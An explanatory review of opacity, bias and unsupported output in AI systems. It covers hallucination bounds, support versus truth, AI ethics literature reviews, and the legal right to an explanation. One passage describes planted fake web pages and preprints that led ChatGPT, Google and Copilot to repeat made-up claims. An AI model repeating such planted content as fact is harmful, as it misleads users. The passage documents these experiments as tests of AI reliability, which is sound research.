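# Opacity and bias in AI systems, and whether retrieved evidence and self-justification reduce unsupported output

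## Opaque systems, biased systems and unsupported answers

Opacity and bias are two of the most common ethical complaints about artificial intelligence (AI). A system is opaque when the people who use it, judge it or are affected by its decisions cannot follow how it gets from input to output. It is biased when its errors, or its treatment of people, differ systematically between groups. People often raise the two complaints together, because someone who cannot see how a system reached a decision will struggle to show that the decision was unfair. But either fault can occur without the other. A lender could publish a simple formula that disadvantages older applicants, and a system that nobody can follow might treat every group alike.

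Systems that write text also produce statements with no evidence behind them, in the same fluent prose as the rest of their output. The usual remedy is to have the system search a collection of records and answer from what it finds, and often to have it give reasons or check its own draft as well. Knowing which systems were criticized as opaque or biased helps in judging what this remedy could do about those faults.

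### Systems that score people and systems that write

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) separates AI built for one task from AI built for no particular task. A task-specific system predicts a single outcome. Its developers start with past cases, each with a description (an applicant's income and debts, say) and a known result (repaid or defaulted). They fit a program to reproduce the results from the descriptions and hope it will also get new cases right. Systems that score credit, screen tenants or sift job applicants work this way. Programs that rank hospital patients by urgency or match a face to a name broadly do too.

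Most of the classic cases of opacity and bias come from such scoring systems. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of the Apple Card, a credit card that Goldman Sachs managed. A group of married couples compared their credit limits online and found that each wife's was much lower than her husband's. Goldman Sachs replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. That reply does not rule out bias, since other inputs can stand in for one that the developers left out, as a postcode can for race or income. The customers had little information beyond the limits themselves.

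Developers train general-purpose systems on text instead of past decisions. They hide words in ordinary writing and train a model to fill them in, so the original text provides the right answers and nobody has to label anything. The resulting model can draft a legal document, tell a children's story or write code, though its developers didn't train it specifically for any of these. Retrieval grounding, which developed around these text generators, means searching a collection of documents (a corpus) for passages relevant to a question and giving them to the model to answer from. It suits text generators because they can produce statements that somebody could look up, such as a description of a drug's side effects. A credit score is a forecast about one person, so no document contains it.

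Text generators are also used as scoring systems, however. Wang and colleagues note that general-purpose models are used in hiring, lending and housing, where they raise the old concerns again. They are also used to mark essays. According to *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), older marking programs combined features of writing that linguists had worked out by hand, sometimes using only linear regression. An examiner can now give a language model an essay and a marking scheme and ask for a score, but may not know how or why the model produced it. In such uses, anyone applying a remedy for unsupported text also has to deal with complaints that first arose about scores.

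### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Given a question, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness but favouring the more likely tokens, and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text until the model produces a token that marks the end.

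This procedure gives a probability to whole texts as well as to single tokens. For a text of *m* tokens, the probability is a product:

P(t₁, …, tₘ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₘ | t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of a token given all those before it. As *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out, it follows that any model that predicts the next token can also generate documents, although people want different things from a predictor and from a writer. A good predictor matches the text that people actually produce. A reader of the generated text mostly wants it to be true.

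The probabilities come from training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a model passes its input through layers of simple connected units, and when its prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, and then refine the model with further training on chosen examples and feedback. The weights end up encoding the regularities of the text, including many facts, but they do not index those facts by source document. A model on its own looks nothing up when it writes, and it produces correct and invented sentences by the same steps. People cannot simply read those steps off the weights, and the report describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

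In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

A model gives a date when asked for a birthday because sentences about birthdays are common, and it has learned well that a date follows "was born on". But no pattern links people to their birthdays. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong, and the sentence is equally good English with any of them.

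Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. Suppose one uses the model as a sorter, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Test the sorter on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half plausible errors. Then, roughly,

error rate of generated text ≳ 2 × error rate of the sorter

The exact inequality subtracts the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays, and a measure of how far off the model's probabilities are overall. Where there is no pattern, the sorter's error rate is near one half, so the bound on generated errors approaches one. A companion result on rare facts implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

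The bound covers models that have completed only the first stage of training, and it does not make errors unavoidable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would make none. Kalai and colleagues think models still guess after later training because of how developers grade them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing can only help the score. This claim about incentives across a whole field is harder to establish than the bound, but it would explain why a model supplies a birthday that it has been asked to leave out.

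Few people now use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface and web search, so the model may well have a retrieved document in its context when it answers. One can then check whether the document supports the answer, which was not possible in the birthday case.

### Supported is not the same as true

Checking an answer requires breaking it into claims, the smallest statements that can be judged on their own. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, show that a claim may need context before it can be checked. "He was 25 years old" is uncheckable until somebody specifies who and when, as in "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' came out." Their test of support is whether a reader would agree with the claim after "According to" and the source are put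 in front of it. A Wikipedia paragraph gives Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, which makes him 25 at the time, so the claim is supported, and it is also true.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude the quality of the source from their test, so a false claim can pass. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a made-up ranking of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs on a personal website. The page put Germain first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Anyone who checked those answers against the page would have had to mark them as supported, even though they were false.

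Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and in early 2024 began planting it in two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer-reviewed). By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot was describing it as a "relatively rare condition". At least one of the preprints also contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up", so it could seem to support the claim only to someone who had not read all of it.

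A claim is unsupported if the supplied or cited evidence does not back it, whether the evidence contradicts it or contains nothing on the point. An unsupported claim can still be true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had programs summarise BBC news articles, including one about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament who had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. One program's one-sentence summary placed the election in 2016, which was correct but unsupported, because the article does not give the year. The summary also named the candidate as Conservative MP Zac Goldwin, who does not exist, so that claim was both unsupported and false. It made Goldwin the Labour candidate, which the article contradicts.

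A claim that contradicts its source can still be true. *FaithBench* (2024), a test of machine-written summaries, gives the hypothetical example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that says "water is odorless" would contradict the passage but be correct.

In the BBC experiment, unsupported content was very often false as well. Human annotators found unsupported content in more than 70% of the one-sentence summaries, and where a program had added material from outside the article, over 90% of the additions were wrong. The link is plausibly weaker in today's models, which are far larger than the early programs tested, because the programs with prior training on large amounts of general text had the highest share of true additions. How likely an unsupported claim is to be false depends on the model and the task.

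The popular term "hallucination" is used for two different faults. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats it as the opposite of faithfulness to a source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines it as plausible content that is not factual. Two published hallucination rates may therefore measure different things, so comparing them requires knowing which fault each study counted.

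Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define the difference between support and truth in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They treat an answer as a set of claims and compare it with a reference. Under a support criterion, the answer fails if the reference does not back every claim. Under a truth criterion, it fails only if some claim contradicts the reference or is a false specific statement, such as a wrong name or date. A bare correct answer passes both criteria, and a plainly wrong one fails both. A correct answer with a true detail added from outside the reference fails on support but passes on truth. That failure is unfair in a general-knowledge quiz, but Valjakka and colleagues allow that support is often the right target for a system meant to answer from given records. A nurse reading a summary of a patient's file, for example, cannot tell from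 the file whether an added detail is true.

### What the remedy might fix

Developers often combine retrieval grounding with self-justification. Self-justification is any step in which the model gives reasons or evidence for its answer, or checks a draft against evidence, before the user sees the answer. Examples include citing a passage and writing a chain of thought, which is the model's written reasoning before its final answer.

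People hope these methods will do more than improve accuracy. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, credit retrieval with correcting a model's internal errors and biases and making its answers easier to trace. But "biases" here need not mean differences between groups of people, and tracing an answer to a document does not necessarily show how the model produced it. These hopes are better considered separately.

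Retrieval was meant to reduce unsupported claims. Researchers can test this fairly directly by comparing answers with and without the retrieved passages and counting the claims that the evidence does not support.

Citing retrieved documents may not make a system less opaque. A citation gives the reader a document to open but doesn't show whether the model relied on it. A written chain of reasoning has the same problem, because the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

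To find out whether retrieved evidence or self-justification makes a system less biased, one has to compare the system's errors or its treatment of people across groups, with and without the remedy. Counting unsupported claims cannot show this, because the count can fall for everyone while one group still gets worse answers than another. A model could also support every claim with a passage from records that themselves treat some people worse.

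## What reviews of the ethics literature list as risks

Claims that bias or opacity is a leading risk of AI are often based on reviews, which are papers that collect and categorize what others have written about AI ethics. A review is good evidence of what researchers worry about, but weaker evidence of what goes wrong in practice.

### From search to count

Reviewers search databases with fixed terms, discard most of the results based on titles and abstracts, and read the rest in full. They then code these texts by labelling each relevant passage and grouping the labels into topics.

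Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI risk repository* how they selected documents for the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from other people's lists. Their searches found 17,288 records, of which they screened 7,945. Software called ASReview used their decisions to predict which records were likely to be relevant and showed those first. One of their conditions for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row. On the first attempt, the software ranked one of four papers that the team already knew to be important several thousand places down the queue. After they switched to another model, that paper appeared within the first two records. They kept 43 documents at this stage, and experts' later recommendations brought the total to 74.

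For *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), Hagendorff ran 29 keywords through several search engines and took only the first 25 results for each (50 from one engine). This gave 1,674 results, or 1,120 without duplicates. Screening left 162 papers, and reference lists and later monitoring added 17, making 179. Hagendorff coded these paragraph by paragraph, creating a new label whenever a new ethical argument, principle or risk appeared. Merging similar labels left 378 issues in 19 topics.

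The count of 378 depends partly on how finely Hagendorff divided the material. The MIT repository's growth shows the same effect. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that version 2 added 13 frameworks and about 300 risks, while version 3 added nine frameworks and about 600 risks. Version 3 added more risks because its new frameworks had longer lists, not because AI had become more dangerous.

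Counting papers instead of labels avoids this problem, but the count does not show how many systems are biased or how much harm they do. If 25 of 39 papers raise bias, then 25 sets of authors thought it worth raising, and they may all have had the same few cases in mind.

### The main catalogues

In 2016, when the debate was mostly about systems that score and sort people, Mittelstadt and others published an early overview of the subject. It lists six concerns, which a lender's scoring program can illustrate. The program finds that people with certain spending habits tend to default, but this doesn't prove that a particular applicant will (inconclusive evidence). The applicant cannot see how those habits led to a refusal (inscrutable evidence). The records behind the score may be wrong or incomplete (misguided evidence). Refusals may fall more heavily on one group even if the records are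 accurate (unfair outcomes). Lenders may come to see people as risk profiles, which changes how they deal with everyone (transformative effects). When a refusal turns out to be a mistake, it may be hard to find the cause or the person responsible (traceability). *The Ethics of Algorithms* (Aggarwal, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) built on this overview after research had grown substantially.

Hagendorff's review covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. It excludes arguments about older methods such as classification and prediction, including disputes over conventional credit scoring. Fairness still ranks first among the 19 topics, by a wide margin. Hallucinations rank fourth, after safety and harmful content, and transparency ranks thirteenth.

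Huang, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies*, carried out a systematic mapping study, a review that charts the topics a field covers. They narrowed 5,013 search results to 39 studies from 2020 to 2024, found 130 ethical issues in them, and grouped the issues under five headings based on existing guidelines, such as the EU's AI Act. They list privacy as an issue in 26 of the 39 studies, bias in 25, safety in 20, transparency in 17 and accountability in 10.

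The MIT repository is larger because Slattery and colleagues collected whole lists of risks. Version 4, released in December 2025, contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, grouped into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The repository's front page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, gives matching totals. The documents cover an average of eight of the 24 subdomains each, and none covers more than 20.

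*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of chatbots that give patients information about long-term conditions. It includes 24 studies from 373 search results. All 24 tested ChatGPT's answers, some alongside other chatbots, and 13 relied on panels of two to five experts. The most prominent ethical concern was accuracy and reliability. Another was sourcing, including references to articles that do not exist.

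Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, selected 88 studies from 3,003 records for a review aimed at managers. The review classes bias and transparency gaps as "technical risks", along with security threats and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Technical risks account for 32% of the review's risk codes.

### One risk under several names

Slattery and colleagues warn that people use one name for different risks and different names for the same risk. "Privacy", for instance, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to a government watching people. The terms for the three risks that matter here vary in the same way.

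| Catalogue | Opacity | Bias | Unsupported output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mittelstadt and others (2016) | Inscrutable evidence; partly traceability | Unfair outcomes | No separate concern; misguided evidence is closest |
| Hagendorff | Transparency – Explainability, 13th of 19 topics | Fairness – Bias, 1st | Hallucinations, 4th |
| Huang and colleagues | Transparency, 17 of 39 papers | Bias, 25 papers | Misinformation, a theme under safety, 11 papers |
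| Slattery and colleagues | Lack of transparency or interpretability, under system safety and failures | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups | False or misleading information, under misinformation |
| Anil and colleagues | Undisclosed sources, under sourcing | Health inequality; weaker information in some languages | Accuracy and reliability; invented references |
| Jafari and colleagues | Transparency gaps, under technical risks | Bias and fairness violations, under technical risks | No separate heading |

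Hagendorff includes the concentration of power in large AI laboratories, unequal access to AI and a lack of diversity among researchers under fairness. Slattery and colleagues put the concentration of power in a different domain. Part of fairness's lead in Hagendorff's ranking may therefore reflect how broadly the topic is defined. Huang and colleagues extend the topic further to include "temporal bias", which arises when a model's training data stop at a certain date and its answers go out of date. Temporal bias need not involve a difference between groups of people. Giving the model newer documents is an obvious thing to try for temporal bias, but not for a system that marks down women's job applications.

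The word "transparency" also covers complaints that call for different remedies. Of the 17 papers that Huang and colleagues' study lists under transparency, 15 are about explaining how a model reaches its output, and two are about companies that do not reveal their training data. Hagendorff's transparency topic includes telling users what a model does badly. Anil and colleagues complain that chatbots often gave no references unless someone asked for them. Citing real documents would largely address that last complaint.

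Unsupported output is even harder to find in these lists, because most of them define the problem as false or misleading information. That leaves no obvious place for a true statement that the evidence does not support. Anil and colleagues come closest by listing invented references, since a source that does not exist cannot support a claim.

A review's choice of headings and search terms can reverse a ranking. In Hagendorff's review, hallucinations rank well ahead of transparency. In Huang and colleagues' study, transparency appears in 17 papers and misinformation in 11. Huang and colleagues had chosen transparency as one of their five headings in advance, and their search terms included "transparency" and "accountability". Papers on opacity were therefore easier for them to find and already had a category. The two reviews may still reflect some real difference in what their sources discuss,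 but readers cannot infer it from the rankings.

### Often mentioned, and how severe

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is. In late 2025, 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026). This was a Delphi study, which gathers judgments over several rounds to see where experts come to agree and where they do not.

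MIT Sloan reports that five risks were considered most likely to cause the most severe harm in the next five years: dangerous capabilities, competitive pressures, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Discrimination and opacity are not among the five, although fairness leads Hagendorff's list. False information is included, but as a risk to society it covers far more than unsupported sentences in a chatbot's answers.

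These ratings are forecasts on a scale that extends to catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A common but moderate harm, such as a smaller credit limit for thousands of women, may not stand out on such a scale, though it could still be among the harms that people are most likely to experience.

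Counting real incidents could be another way to estimate frequency. Two of the frameworks that the MIT AI Risk Initiative added in version 4 do this. One sorts 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and the other draws on 135 incidents involving chatbots and similar systems. These counts reflect what interests journalists and others who report incidents, rather than what interests researchers. An invented citation in a court filing is easy to notice and makes a good story, but a hiring system that ranks older applicants lower may never be reported, partly because no single applicant can see the pattern.

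### What the reviews recommend

The reviews describe many remedies but few tests of them. Huang and colleagues sort the proposals in the 39 papers they reviewed into five themes: ethical frameworks, bias mitigation, interpretability, informing and empowering users, and oversight. None of these themes is about retrieval. The largest, informing and empowering users, appears in 16 papers and ranges from telling people that they are talking to a machine to checking a model's output for signs of hallucination.

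Huang and colleagues give two different counts of how many papers evaluated these remedies. In their introduction, they report that 13 of the 39 papers did some empirical evaluation, either to investigate a strategy or to validate it, and that the other 26 were conceptual. In their results, they report that only five papers had evaluated their strategies or recommendations. The other eight may have done a different kind of evaluation, but Huang and colleagues do not explain the gap. Even by the higher count, two thirds of the papers proposed a remedy without testing it.

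Tests can also make a remedy seem more effective than it is. One of the papers that Huang and colleagues reviewed discusses methods for removing bias from word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. The methods scored well on measures that their own developers had chosen, but often hid the bias without removing it. Huang and colleagues also report that people still take health advice from chatbots without checking it, despite guidelines.

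Many of Hagendorff's sources stress that people should check AI output for hallucinations themselves. In the more recent health literature, Anil and colleagues recommend retrieval-augmented generation as an "auditable" design, one that lets somebody follow the path from a question to the answer. This is their own suggestion, not a finding of the 24 studies they reviewed. Those studies tested only general-purpose chatbots, not systems built for health. A few included tools with web search, such as Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Chat, but the review does not compare answers with and without retrieved documents, so it does not measure how much retrieval helps.

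*Ethical Imperatives for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Clinical Nursing*, a January 2026 opinion article by Tu, Shi and colleagues, makes the fullest case for retrieval. They expect retrieval to give nurses more accurate and up-to-date advice and to reduce errors from old or incomplete information. They are more cautious about its effect on opacity and bias. Showing sources can make a system more transparent, they write, but clinicians may still be unable to see how the model combined those sources with what it learned in training. Retrieval could also add to the model's existing bias, because a system that searches records that include few minority patients may give those patients worse advice.

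One example is about preventing pressure injuries, the wounds that patients can develop from lying in one position. A nurse's tool retrieved a 2014 guideline that recommended turning the patient every two hours on a standard foam surface. Newer guidance called for a schedule suited to the individual patient and closer monitoring of those at high risk. The nurse followed the old guideline and missed the early signs of a deep injury. Checking the tool's advice against the retrieved guideline would not have revealed the problem, because the guideline fully supported the advice.

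### Is the literature too negative?

Hagendorff criticizes much of the literature that the review covers, first because papers on the ethics of generative AI give far more weight to harms than to benefits, and sometimes mention only harms. Hagendorff thinks this can lead to bad decisions, since someone deciding whether to use a system needs to know both. Hagendorff coded opportunities and benefits where papers discussed them, so the imbalance does not come from omitting them during coding. The choice of search terms could still have favoured papers about harm, and Hagendorff accepts that it influenced the results.

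One reply is that this literature exists to find harms, so focusing on them is no more biased than a building inspector's report that lists only faults. Hagendorff partly agrees, noting that a focus on harm fits the purpose of deontological ethics, which judges actions by duties and not only by their results. The reply works for a catalogue of risks, but not for a hospital's decision about whether to adopt a system, because the harm of going without it also counts.

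Hagendorff's second complaint is that authors repeat claims from earlier papers and others cite the repetition, so the claims soon look well established. Reviews can add to this repetition. Slattery and colleagues mention an earlier taxonomy with an entry called "governance - regulation", which matches the name of one of Hagendorff's 19 topics, so their repository probably counts some risks that Hagendorff had already collected from others.

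Copying can also distort the facts. Jafari and colleagues write that Buolamwini and Gebru found error rates in facial recognition "up to 34 times higher" for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The percentage seems to have become a multiple in copying, which understates the gap, since 34.7 is about 43 times 0.8.

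The third complaint is that the evidence for some of these risks is weak. Hagendorff traced the claim that language models could help people create dangerous pathogens to a handful of experiments, and judged that these experiments did not show models to be more useful for this than search engines. Hagendorff also questioned the evidence on leaks of personal information, because models seemed poor at linking details to the right person, and on carbon emissions, because one comparison found that AI emitted less than humans doing the same tasks.

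These rebuttals also have little support, since Hagendorff cites only one source for the counter-evidence in each case. They date from early 2024, and a lack of evidence about the models of that time tells us little about the far more capable models of late 2026. Hagendorff also listed cyberattacks as a risk with sparse evidence, but the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues later ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe risks. Their ranking does not clearly refute Hagendorff, because they may have read the same literature that Hagendorff criticizes.

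Hagendorff's examples of inflated risks do not include bias, opacity or hallucinations. The health review gives a reason to take unsupported output seriously, because the studies it covers put questions to chatbots and judged the answers. Accuracy was the most prominent concern, but the chatbots were generally accurate on common medical questions and did worse on rare or complex ones, so how often a complaint is made can be a misleading guide to how serious the problem is. References were a clearer weakness. Anil and colleagues report wrong, invented or irrelevant references in at least 33% of cases, citing two of the 24 studies for that figure.

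## Why AI systems are opaque and what harm that does

A system can be opaque for different reasons, and fixing one may not fix another, though the reviews mostly treat opacity as one risk. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) names three reasons: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and form of the models that machine learning produces.

### Secrecy, lack of knowledge and scale

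Companies and governments have good and bad reasons for secrecy. A lender may want to protect a formula from competitors or avoid awkward questions about it. A spam filter would be easy to evade if its rules were published. Legal or organizational measures can remedy secrecy without changing the system itself. A regulator can order the owner to publish how the system works or, if publication would do damage, to open it to an auditor under a duty of confidentiality.

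Most people would learn very little from published code, though, because reading code is a specialist skill. Burrell calls this problem technical illiteracy. The remedy is education, or an intermediary, such as a technically trained journalist or lawyer, to explain in ordinary words what the code does.

The scale and form of a model can also prevent experts from understanding its decisions, even when they have full access to it. One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter that learns a weight for each word from emails that people have already sorted. To judge a new email, the filter combines the weights of the words in it and checks the total against a threshold. Each step is simple arithmetic. But a person recognizes a scam by its story, such as a stranger who needs help moving a fortune out of the country, while the filter's verdict comes from many small weights on words that mean little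 by themselves. A list of the weights fully accounts for the decision, yet it may not contain a reason that anybody would recognize. This kind of opacity requires a technical remedy. Developers can build a simpler model, or researchers can look for ways to translate the existing one into terms people understand. Failing that, testers can judge the model by its outputs alone.

A commercial chatbot is usually opaque in all three ways. The company keeps the weights private, few users could make sense of them, and the company's own engineers cannot trace a particular sentence of output back through billions of weights.

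Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, also distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when people could understand it with enough skill and time but don't have them. An expert may face too many connections to trace, or the developers may replace the model before the expert finishes reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle when no human is in a position to understand it. For example, it might rewrite its own program while running, so that nobody can later be certain which code ran. Secrecy and lack of knowledge cause only opacity in practice. Wood and Rebera think virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both senses.

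The claim that AI systems are opaque in principle is the more doubtful one. A developer can record every number in a model and replay every calculation, so nothing is lost the way a rewritten program is. But people lack a way to turn the numbers into concepts. Wood and Rebera count undiscovered mathematics as a cause of opacity in principle, so some of this opacity may be temporary, and research might remove it. If it is permanent, the only choices are to avoid such systems or to rely on testing them.

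### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed CK automatically and concluded that CK could not be relied on to pay. When CK asked how it had reached this conclusion, the agency disclosed information that suggested CK's credit was good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

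CK could insist on being solvent but could not point to a specific mistake. The agency might have held a wrong record, given too much weight to a correct one, or judged CK by the payment habits of people with similar details. Each possibility calls for a different objection, and CK could not tell which to make without seeing how the agency had reached its result. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken data protection law by not giving meaningful information. Vienna's city authority, which had to enforce the ruling, then concluded that the agency had done enough. CK went back to court, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2025. Most such refusals probably go unchallenged, because few people would spend more than five years on a dispute over a phone contract.

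Unlike CK, an auditor can compare many decisions, which would show whether the agency often rejected people who later paid their bills. But an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs still has to guess at the cause, and the agency needs to know the cause before it can repair the fault. Opacity also makes it harder to rule out particular behaviours, as Wood and Rebera point out. A tester finds only the faults that show up in the cases tested, and chooses those cases based on their own idea of what might go wrong.

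Responsibility was split between the agency, which assessed the customer, and the phone company, which refused the contract. If a third company had built the scoring software, it could have said that it did neither. Opacity makes this worse, because nobody can assign blame for a fault they can't locate. A common answer is to require a person to approve each decision, but Wood and Rebera note that this person may not understand the system, may have no time to intervene, or may simply defer to the machine. The person can then be blamed for the decision without having had much control over it.

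The phone company's staff also had no way to tell whether this was one of the agency's inaccurate scores. Wood and Rebera describe a camera system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard can correct the mistake because the video is separate evidence and shows that the person has no weapon. Shop staff with only a score have nothing to compare it with. If the same camera system controlled an autonomous weapon, there might be no guard to correct it.

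Even experts who can see the evidence themselves can defer too much to an AI system. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The study did not test whether showing the system's workings would have helped, so it shows that misplaced trust is dangerous but not that opacity caused that trust.

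### Interpretable models or tested ones

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks organizations should stop using opaque models for decisions like these wherever they can. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she contrasts two approaches. One is to use an interpretable model, meaning one that people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules. The other is to keep the opaque model and build a second, simpler one that imitates its outputs and serves as an explanation.

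Rudin objects to the second approach partly on logical grounds. If the explanation matched the original model in every case, the organization could discard the model and use the explanation instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the model in the other 10%, and the person who receives it may not know whether their case is one of them.

Organizations accept such explanations because they assume that an interpretable model would be less accurate. Rudin argues that this assumption is often false when the inputs are meaningful items such as age or number of debts. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin and colleagues used an algorithm to derive a short set of rules from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged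 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and they predict no arrest for everyone else. They were about as accurate as COMPAS.

A 19-year-old man with no record could fairly object to the first rule, which counts his age and sex against him, but he and his lawyer can at least see what to challenge.

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers found out how it works, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood in bipolar disorder. Doctors had good reason to use both drugs because they helped patients. Medicine's explanations have often been wrong, and doctors have harmed patients by trusting plausible theories over careful tests. London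 therefore thinks that a well-tested opaque system can be a better choice than a less accurate one that doctors understand. An interpretable model might also mislead doctors if they take its statistical associations for causes.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but a rule-learning program trained on the same data learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. Sending them home because of the rule could have killed them. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same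 pattern and might have learned others that they could not see.

This favours Rudin, because testing the network on more past patients, who had received the same intensive care, would not have exposed the problem. London can rightly answer that predicting deaths is a different task from deciding whom to send home, and that the hospital should have tested the decision itself. But a trial would have found the fault by putting people with asthma at risk, whereas a doctor could find it by reading one line. Caruana and colleagues later built an interpretable model for the same problem that was at least as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with.

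The asthma rule was easy to catch because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous. But people who can see a model's workings do not always catch its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at anticipating its predictions than those who could not, but worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because the extra detail distracted them. The participants were ordinary people, not property valuers, which limits how far the result applies to experts such as doctors or judges.

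Rudin's case is weaker for systems that generate text. No short list of rules can draft a letter or answer an open question, so a hospital that wants a text generator cannot currently choose an interpretable one of similar ability. London's comparison with drugs also fits these systems badly. A drug stays the same after its trial and doctors prescribe it for a known condition, whereas users ask a chatbot about almost anything and its developer may replace the model within months. Earlier results may therefore be weak evidence about the current version.

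A good test result also does not settle an individual complaint. A hospital choosing a scanner mostly needs to know how often it is wrong. But CK already had reason to think the agency was wrong about CK, and an error rate of 2% would not have shown whether CK's case was one of the errors.

### The legal right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These duties can still apply when one company produces a score and another uses it to make a decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice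 held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it.

CK's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, settled much of what the information must contain. The Court ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data, in a form that CK could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, a lender could say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed one fewer payment. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh CK's right to the information against the agency's interest in secrecy.

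The ruling addresses both secrecy and lack of technical knowledge, since the company must make an intelligible disclosure. It does less about opacity caused by scale, because a company can change one input at a time and rerun the system to find out what would have changed a result, without understanding why the change matters. That helps an applicant who wants to know what to fix, but it would not have revealed why the pneumonia data made asthma look safe.

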